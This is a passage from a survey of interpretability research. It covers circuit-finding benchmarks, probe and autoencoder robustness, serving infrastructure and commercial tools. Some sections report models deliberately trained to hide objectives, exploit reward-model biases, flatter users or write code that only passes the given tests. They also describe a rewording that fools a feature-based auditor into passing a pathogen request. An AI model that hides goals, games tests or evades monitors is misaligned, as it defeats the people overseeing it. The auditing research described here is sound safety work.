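Both tests can mislead, even in a tiny network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Disabling either component alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal. Someone who disabled one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the Mary and John circuit, where backup heads took over from the disabled name movers.

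Now suppose a researcher scores each possible circuit by setting the components outside it to 0:

| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of outputs show the network's ordinary behaviour, and three circuits match it perfectly. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence does not single out one answer, and more evidence of the same kind would not help. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here the correct circuit is larger than the two wrong ones, which are the same size.

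Forcing A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B, and forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both components matches the real network in every column. These interventions were easy to choose because the network's design was known. In a large model, a backup component may take over only in certain contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions would expose it.

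The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers would also report how much the explanation changes with different data or random seeds. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. In the example, someone who had seen only the ordinary behaviour should report "A, B or both".

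One objection is that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes, have been statistical remedies introduced case by case. Even if a network really does run one particular algorithm, so that only one explanation is true, researchers still need evidence that distinguishes it from the others. The proposal is harder to follow in full for a large model, because nobody can list every circuit that fits, but the random controls and repeat runs are much easier. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses without testing them.

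### A shared benchmark

Researchers have often tested new methods with tasks and measures they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit preserves:

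faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer to a contrasting prompt, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. If m is 3.5 for the model, −0.5 for "nothing" and 2.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and average its distance from 1.

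Random circuits had average distances of about 0.7, while EAP-IG, the best method overall, ranged from 0.00 to 0.22. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, which takes far less computation than patching each connection separately. Its lower distances are good evidence that such methods find connections the model relies on, but several different circuits could still score well.

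Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to perform the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified, so that they could check the methods against a known answer. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above one from outside it. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the best version of EAP-IG scored 81 per cent. Patching every connection separately scored only 28 per cent, although it had found very faithful circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. This may be partly because the team ran this slow method on fewer examples. Testing connections one at a time may also be a poor way to predict what happens when many are removed together.

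The other part of the benchmark starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate step, such as carrying the one in addition. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. If a method has correctly located the carry, copying that part of the activation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. These are the results for the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B:

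| How the method divides up the activation | Position of the right choice (colour questions) | Carry in two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned for the hypothesis | 91% | 65% |
| Single numbers in the activation | 73% | 58% |
| Principal components | 74% | 56% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 65% | 55% |
| Whole activation | 68% | 45% |

Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than single numbers in the activation. The learned directions did best, as expected, since their training optimised the same kind of score the benchmark uses. Results for the carry in addition were weak for Llama and at chance for Gemma 2. These models may not carry the one at all (Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, combines a rough total with an exact last digit), or they may represent the carry in a way that none of these methods can isolate. The benchmark can't distinguish between these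 possibilities.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved on these methods. In circuit finding, the gains came from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. In the other part of the benchmark, they came from nonlinear methods. The nonlinear methods' gains are harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible method can score well even if the network doesn't implement the hypothesis. A comparison with random networks would help show how much of the improvement is real.

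### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the more faithful circuit is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They calculated faithfulness from how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's on 100 prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model (or, for one task, an acceptable answer) on 100 other prompts. They counted a pair as misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on this second measure.

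The pairs of circuits came from four automatic methods applied to four well-studied tasks. Depending on the method, faithfulness misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of them. Choosing the wrong circuit reduced agreement with the model by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate, perhaps partly because its circuits were nearly all good and therefore hard to rank.

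Errors were much more serious with a cruder way of disabling the rest of the model, which replaces its signals with zeros. The figures above come from replacing them with signals from another prompt. In a separate experiment, the team deliberately altered a published circuit for completing a range of years, such as one that starts in 1732. Faithfulness misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. The pairs misranked with zeros differed by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

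Geng and colleagues also used small models with planted circuits. In one of them, scoring with zeros ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 72 per cent of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points. A wrong circuit can therefore score higher than the right one even when both are among the candidates, and a better search method would not fix this.

The team proposes that replacing signals from outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it handles unusual inputs well. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the original signals, without changing either circuit. In 96 pairs, restoring at least one set of signals corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find that set and on new ones.

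This supports the explanation for those pairs but doesn't show that the explanation accounts for 96 per cent of all misrankings, because the researchers selected pairs with persistent errors and tried up to 50 sets of signals for each. Their measure of the better circuit is also limited, since it too replaces signals outside the circuit, and a circuit can give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. The study therefore shows that faithfulness is an unreliable way to choose between circuits, but not which circuits are true.

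### What a formal guarantee covers

Benchmarks use fixed prompts, but an attacker can choose new ones. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how sparse autoencoders and transcoders respond to rewording. In its opening example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen relate to the biological sense of "culture". After a small change of wording, the strongest features relate to workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

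One study compared the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase in five families of open models. The score is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of 20 that share 10 score 10/30, or 0.33. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, the average score over layers was 0.37 after replacing one word with a synonym and 0.13 (about 5 of the 20 features shared) after a language model rephrased the whole sentence. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B was more stable, at 0.78 and 0.54.

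Some of this change may be accurate. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21 per cent of the single-word changes, and a good explanation should change when the computation does. To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff measured how far a transcoder can depart from the MLP layer it imitates. They defined a region containing the activations that a set of paraphrases produces, then looked for the smallest δ such that

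|MLP(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ

for every activation h in the region and every number in the output. For a sparse autoencoder, the same condition applies to an activation and its reconstruction. Software for verifying neural networks can prove that a given δ is large enough, and deliberate attacks can show that a smaller one is not.

The gap was large at every layer of GPT-2 and generally grew in later layers. Training a sparse autoencoder with this test in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent at layer 6. Even then, the method could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features after a paraphrase.

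The paper offers a method for getting guarantees about individual layers, tested mostly on GPT-2. Despite its title, it doesn't prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible. Each guarantee covers only the chosen region, and at layer 6 the regions would have to be about five times larger for the guarantees to be joined into one for the whole model. A small δ doesn't show that the features are labeled correctly or that the dictionary has a feature for every danger.

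### Blind auditing games

Auditors want to know whether a tool would help them find a problem that nobody has told them about. Auditing games, like the one that tested natural language autoencoders, can help answer this. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reported a game in which four teams of human investigators examined the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that put chocolate in recipes to exploit a supposed bias in reward models. The teams did not know what flaw they were looking for.

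The organisers had written fictional documents describing 52 such biases and trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new biases described in a prompt. The organisers took this as evidence that they had planted a general objective as well as 47 separate habits. They also trained the model to hide the objective. To win, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to these biases and identify more than 90 per cent of them.

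| Team | Access | Outcome | Time worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | over 14 hours | over 70 |

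On team 1, one researcher working alone gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and found that a feature for reward-model bias was active. The passages that activated this feature led the researcher to the fictional documents, which made up one in 10,000 of those provided. Marks and colleagues later found that semantic search could also have led to these documents.

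Team 3 had the weights but never used them. It made the model begin its answers with text such as a heading for hidden notes, and noticed repeated mentions of reward models. It was about to search the data for that phrase, but a search for a fictional name from one of the training examples turned up the documents first, because the name happened to appear in them too. Team 4 learned that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but identified less than 15 per cent of the model's related behaviours.

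The game is better evidence for the value of training data than for interpretability. Every team with the data won, including the one that did not look inside the model. But there were only four teams, which differed in size and experience, and the data stated the secret explicitly. A flaw that arose gradually from ordinary training might not be described anywhere in the data.

Games with people are also hard to repeat. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out that investigators can't play again once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a similar model for others to practise on. The AI Security Institute ran its own game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance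 on tests).

The largest comparison so far uses AI agents instead of human investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

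| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly not to confess, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

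The tools sometimes produced useful evidence that the agent did not use well. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A stronger agent might do better with the same tools.

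White-box tools helped in some cases. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the autoencoder. But with each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than flaws that develop naturally.

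### Evidence for a deployment decision

The most useful evidence about a monitor is its error rate on realistic, labelled traffic, compared with that of the best simple alternative. Whether the explanation behind the monitor is true matters much less. A sentiment probe that works no better on BERT than on a random network still classifies sentiment, but the random control suggests that the operator could get the same result from the text alone.

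An engineer who plans to change a model based on a circuit needs more evidence than a faithfulness score. The change has to work on new prompts without damaging other abilities, and it has to outperform the obvious alternatives. AxBench makes this last comparison for steering. Ideally, the circuit should also remain faithful under several ways of replacing the rest of the model. MIB is more useful for deciding which research methods to try than for approving a product.

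Auditing games are the closest match to a release audit, provided they include many kinds of flaw and a black-box comparison. They should also include models with no planted flaw, to measure how often auditors report flaws that aren't there. AuditBench's scoring gives little information about such false accusations, since an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still win.

The games also show that a clean audit provides little reassurance. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and the audit catches 58 per cent of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 9.5 per cent. If the audit catches only 22 per cent of flaws, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to 16 per cent. Both figures assume that a real flaw is as easy to find as a planted one.

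None of these tests can prove that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. A formal guarantee is the right kind of evidence for that, but existing guarantees only cover how closely a stand-in matches one layer on a limited set of inputs.

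## What practitioners can install, rent or buy

Free software exists for most of the methods researchers use to study model internals, from probes to attribution graphs. An engineer can install it in minutes and try it on any supported model whose weights are public. Using these methods on a live service is much harder, because software built to serve models quickly discards or rearranges many of the values they need.

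### How a hook works

Most open models run in PyTorch, a Python library in which a model consists of nested modules, such as a layer and the attention and MLP modules inside it. A hook is a function that the user attaches to one of these modules:

1. The user picks a module, such as layer 40, and registers a function on it.
2. The model runs as usual until that module has computed its output.
3. PyTorch passes the output to the function before any later module receives it.
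4. The function either copies the output and leaves it alone, or returns a replacement, which the later layers then use.

Researchers use hooks to copy a layer's output as data for probes and sparse autoencoders, or to replace it when patching and steering. To steer, the hook adds the steering vector to the output and returns the sum. This takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the weights, so removing the hook restores the original model.

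Hooks can only reach values that enter or leave a module. To reach a value computed partway through a module, the user has to rewrite that module. Interpretability libraries exist largely to make more of these intermediate values reachable and to give them the same names in every model.

### Why fast servers get in the way

Companies rarely serve a model with plain PyTorch code. They use engines such as vLLM, a popular open-source program that generates many more tokens per second on the same chips. Much of that speed comes from techniques that make hooks harder to use.

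Inference engines fuse operations, combining several steps into one so that the intermediate results are never written to the chip's main memory. Engineers do this because moving those results to and from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, a widely used fused method, computes attention without storing the full table of attention proportions, so anyone who wants to see the attention pattern has to switch to a slower version. Fusing can also cause errors that are easy to miss. In vLLM's code for Llama models, each layer passes on two vectors per token, the residual stream so far and the newest addition to it, because the next layer adds them and rescales the result in one step. A hook that copies only one of them gets the wrong activation without any error message.

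Engines also record a sequence of chip operations once and replay it for later tokens, which saves the time Python would take to issue each one. An ordinary hook is a Python function, so it doesn't run during a replay. Turning off the recording lets the hook run but slows the model down.

Batching causes a different problem, since an engine processes tokens from many users together. One layer's output might have 300 rows, with 280 for one user's new prompt and 20 for replies in progress to 20 other users. The engineer has to work out which rows belong to which user, because a steering vector added to all 300 would steer the replies to all 21 users.

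When two prompts start with the same text, inference engines often reuse the keys and values stored from the first. The model then doesn't recompute activations for the shared tokens, so a monitor can't read them during the second request and needs saved results from earlier. If someone steered the first request, the reused keys and values can carry the effects into the second.

Large models don't fit on one chip. Llama 3.1 70B has 28,672 neurons in each MLP layer. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, a hook on one chip can read only 3,584 of those neurons. Each chip also has only a partial sum of the layer's output until the chips exchange their results.

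Engineers usually get around this by writing the probe into the model's own code as one more operation. The engine then records and replays the probe with the rest of the model and returns a single score per token. Google's probes in Gemini show that monitoring at scale is possible, but Google controls its own serving software. Outside engineers can modify an open engine in the same way, but they have to keep the modification working with each new version. Servers often store weights at lower precision than research copies do. This shifts the activations slightly, so engineers should measure the probe's error rates again on the served model.

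### What it takes to store activations

A team could instead save the activations and study them later. Take a model with 8,192 numbers per layer and 80 layers, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, and store each number in 2 bytes:

8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token

That is about 1.3 megabytes for a token whose text is about four bytes. A billion tokens need about 1.3 petabytes. A service with 10 million conversations a day, of 1,000 tokens each, would need 13 petabytes of storage daily. Saving the MLP neurons too would add 4.6 megabytes per token.

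Most uses need far less:

| What the team keeps | Per token | Per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 1.3 PB |
| Residual stream at one layer | 16 KB | 16 TB |
| 50 active autoencoder features at one layer | 300 bytes | 300 GB |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 2 GB |

The third row assumes 4 bytes to identify each feature and 2 for its strength. The figures in the last two rows are small because the server analyzes each activation immediately and then discards it, so the team can't run a different analysis on it later.

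A team can keep the text and rerun the model instead of storing its activations. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ for a billion tokens. Eight chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would finish in about 12 hours. For a single investigation, that is usually easier than storing 1.3 petabytes of activations, provided the team has kept the exact prompts and the same weights. Storage makes more sense for training many dictionaries on the same activations. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of dictionaries.

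### The open tools

TransformerLens, a 2022 library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, loads an open model into code with a hook at nearly every step. By default it rearranges some weights to simplify analysis. The model's predictions stay the same, but some activations change, so a probe trained in TransformerLens may not work on the deployed copy of the model.

The nnsight library instead works with a model's original PyTorch code. The user writes an experiment as a short block of Python that refers to the model's own modules, then runs it locally or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service for researchers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how NDIF separates the description of an experiment from the running of the model, so that many users can share the same hardware. NDIF has served models from GPT-2 up to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. At 2 bytes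 per parameter, the Llama model's weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte chips can hold, but the user needs only a laptop. Prompts leave the user's own systems, which may rule NDIF out for a company with confidential data.

SAELens trains sparse autoencoders and loads published ones. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, is a set of files containing trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia is a website for looking up what individual features respond to. The circuit-tracer library, which Anthropic released in 2025, builds attribution graphs.

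| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Models | Use with production servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Prompts, hooks | Activations, altered outputs | Dozens of open models | No, mainly for research code |
| nnsight | Prompts, a block of Python | Any saved value, altered outputs | Most PyTorch models | Partly, can wrap models in vLLM |
| NDIF | An nnsight experiment | The values the user asked to save | Open models it currently hosts | No, a shared research service |
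| SAELens | Activations, or a published autoencoder | A trained dictionary, feature strengths | Open models | No, but engineers can copy dictionaries into a server |
| circuit-tracer | A short prompt, a model and its transcoders | An attribution graph, results of interventions | Open models with suitable transcoders, such as Gemma 2 2B | No |
| Neuronpedia | A feature, a phrase or a prompt | Labels, example passages, steering tests, graphs | Open models with uploaded dictionaries | No, a reference site |
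| Gemma Scope 2 | Activations from Gemma 3 | Feature strengths, reconstructions | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Only if the engineer adds the arithmetic |

The tools work together. Suppose a company's assistant runs on Gemma 3 and keeps refusing harmless questions. An engineer could record its activations with nnsight, convert them into features with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, look up the most active features on Neuronpedia, and then suppress them one at a time to see whether the refusals stop. This might take an afternoon and cost almost nothing. If the model had no published dictionaries, the engineer would first have to train one. If the company has fine-tuned Gemma, the published dictionary may miss whatever the fine-tuning added, and those additions could well be the cause of the refusals.

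Of these tools, nnsight is the closest to production use because it supports vLLM. This support makes large experiments faster, but a company would still need to measure how much its own interventions slow the server and check whether they keep users' requests separate.

Running a dictionary continuously takes much more compute than running a probe. Each activation vector in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so the encoder for a dictionary with 65,536 entries needs 2 × 5,376 × 65,536, or about 700 million, operations per token. That is 1.3 per cent of what the model itself needs, which may be acceptable at one layer. Running a dictionary of this size at all 62 layers would add about 81 per cent to the model's compute.

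### What an API leaves out

Businesses that rent a closed model through an API (a connection through which one program uses another) send text and receive text. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but these come from the end of the computation. Without access to the model's activations, customers can't train a probe, add a steering vector, patch one run into another or trace a circuit. They also can't check a provider's claims about its own internal monitors.

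Fine-tuning through an API changes the model's weights, but the customer still can't see them. Embedding services return vectors, but generally from a separate model, so a classifier trained on them can't be used to learn how the rented chat model works. A customer can study an open model as a stand-in for ideas, but a direction found in one model generally has no meaning in another. That leaves black-box testing, which did better than white-box tools in AuditBench.

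Outsiders get deeper access only by invitation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would examine its models from inside. Assessors get access to resources such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive.

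Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Under Apollo's terms, for example, its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Ordinary customers have no comparable way to find out why a rented model made a mistake.

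### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire sells Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging models. Its *Build AI models the way you write software* describes a workspace for training and debugging, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. The company says Silico works on all types of AI model and can show whether a prediction rests on real understanding or a spurious correlation, diagnose problems such as undertraining, and help a model generalise from less data. Customers have to request access.

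The page gives no error rates or comparisons with simpler methods to support these claims about what the product can do. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that one approach cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks. It also reports that in another project, feedback from the internals of a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into a finished design) led to about 30 per cent more viable candidate materials.

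The cost figure is easy to believe, since Google's cyberattack probe saved far more. But a customer would also want to know how often the intervention fixed a bad answer and how often it spoiled a good one. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the spoiled answers if they don't cover the customer's task.

Goodfire's published research is easier to assess. Others can test its measurements of neurons in an open Qwen model, as inneratom-ai did. Goodfire has also published its work on probes for reward hacking, and in January 2025 it released downloadable sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

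Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory that publishes the data and code behind its models, described how Goodfire used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour. The work concerned preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. This can improve the model overall while weakening a safeguard in some contexts. Tracing a fault to the training examples that caused it requires access to those examples, and most companies that release model weights keep their training data private. A customer who builds on one of those models may therefore get less from the same tools than Goodfire did with Ai2's.

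None of this is an independent test of Silico. A sensible buyer would ask for a trial on a fault whose cause they already know, while a second team works on the same fault using only prompts, training data and ordinary evaluation.

### The talks with OpenAI

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other leaders spoke with the startup several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, had announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

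Goodfire and OpenAI are now working together through the embedded assessments. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform on the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

That description seems fair, and it makes the arrangement more relevant to practical use. OpenAI, a leading developer with its own interpretability researchers, has decided that Goodfire's tools are worth trying on frontier models. Only the results will show what the tools contribute. The price OpenAI was prepared to discuss is better evidence of demand after an alarming summer than of the tools' accuracy. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome, so its published findings will be more credible if they include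 faults that the platform missed.

### A bank's monitoring method

Banks have a practical reason to be interested in mechanistic interpretability because they already employ people to check their pricing and risk models. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, an October podcast for the trade publication Risk.net, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability.

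This is evidence that analysts at Barclays have developed such a method, but it doesn't establish that the bank relies on it in a live system. Like any method that reads activations, it needs access to the model's internals. A bank that rents a closed model for customer service could monitor only the text, or run an open model alongside it and hope that the two behave alike.

### What newcomers make of the tools

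Most open tools require the user to program and to know how a transformer works. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens so that users don't have to program and can know less about transformers. It runs in a browser, uses models on NDIF and shows a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word that the logit lens decodes from the activation at that token and layer.

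The user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. In the main example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Dragging in a layer-20 activation from a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris".

The result shows that this one activation was enough to change this one answer, but not that the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower only at that spot or that layer 20 matters for other landmarks. A researcher would repeat the patch across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts before generalizing. When a patch has no effect, newcomers can't tell whether that negative result is informative or caused by a badly written prompt or a broken tool.

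In an early workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, one student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A single prompt is not enough to show that the model associates women with cabin crew, and the student could not see how to get from it to a general claim. Nine of the ten students who finished the exercise found something potentially interesting, but as a group they struggled to design experiments to test whether it held more widely.

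The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer, on 61 people without a background in AI. Afterwards they took a 13-question quiz on how language models produce text:

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
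| Topics where self-rating exceeded accuracy | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The difference in quiz scores was inconclusive. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 points or more. PatchLens clearly encouraged people to experiment, but there is no sign that they learned more as a result.

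The self-ratings suggest a risk of overconfidence. PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, but they answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. The gaps were largest on the three topics where PatchLens users scored lowest, including the difference between a model being confident and being correct. This difference matters when reading the display, which shades every cell by probability.

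This evidence is indirect because nobody had to interpret a patch in the quiz, so the study can't show how often people misread one. The comparison by topic also depends on converting a five-point scale into percentages, and most topics had only one question. Lincroft and colleagues link the pattern to earlier findings that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and applied them beyond what the methods support. They argue that an interface should state next to the result what a single intervention cannot establish, and say that PatchLens only partly does so.

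## Why the tools remain at an early stage

These tools remain at an early stage partly because researchers can build a career in interpretability without showing that anyone outside the field could use their results. When a practical question comes up, there is also often an easier way to answer it than using these tools.

### Little reward for being useful

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal other than interpretability. They rate such work on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify what to do, from a vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how strong the evidence is that doing it helps. Early circuit studies such as the one on Mary and John, which serve as groundwork for others, rate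 low on both scales, while Anthropic's analysis of activations during a safety audit of Claude rates high on both.

Academic incentives do little to move work up either scale. Reviewers will accept a paper for a new method alone, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on an established benchmark, and the benchmarks have moved from toy problems, such as recognising handwritten digits, to realistic ones. Interpretability has no agreed benchmarks, although MIB and AxBench are a start. Orgad and colleagues point to a study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers often cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas and seldom because a paper changed how someone trained, designed or evaluated a model.

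At the 2025 workshop, 21.8 per cent of papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Counting a paper on a single reviewer's objection pushes the figure up. But the workshop was specifically about actionable interpretability, so submitters had presumably tried harder than most to be useful, and some reviewers may have had doubts that they didn't write down. The share across the whole field could easily be higher.

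These problems reinforce one another. Researchers who don't aim at practical use don't run the comparisons that a product team would want. Product teams then have no reason to adopt the methods, so researchers never find out how the methods fail in use.

There are exceptions. Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model, to find harmful examples in a robot's training data. They got state-of-the-art results with only 33 per cent of the original data. Influence functions don't describe any mechanism, though, so this result provides little evidence about circuits or features. Schut and colleagues found new chess concepts inside a model, and human players could then learn them. Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes are a small fraction of the literature.

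### Easy cases and second explanations

Many studies examine small models doing simplified tasks, often choosing a single next token. This is a sensible way to test a new method, but the findings may not carry over to realistic use. DeepMind's team gave this as one of its reasons for changing direction, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. The study of web agents that invented search boxes had this problem.

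Limited access widens the gap, because most outsiders can apply these methods only to open models. Even invited reviewers may have limited evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment for the evaluation group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on the text of Anthropic's internal report.

Simple experiments are also easy to misread. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave the example of a well-known paper from David Bau's research group. The group edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have changed the fact stored in the model, because the model also gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower.

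Nanda compares a model's factual knowledge to a database. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome could replace the old record, or it could leave that record in place and add ten new ones that drown it out. The model would give the same train directions to the tower in either case. Later work found a bug consistent with the second possibility. When a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked which city Barack Obama was born in, the edited model answered Rome.

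Nanda still thinks highly of the original paper, which was an early sign that models hold structured knowledge of the world. But the difference between deleting knowledge and suppressing it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to release a model's weights without its knowledge of biological weapons. If the knowledge is still there, someone with full control of the model can undo the suppression much more easily than they could teach the model the subject from scratch. Nanda suggested renaming the field of unlearning "knowledge suppression".

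### When reading and asking are enough

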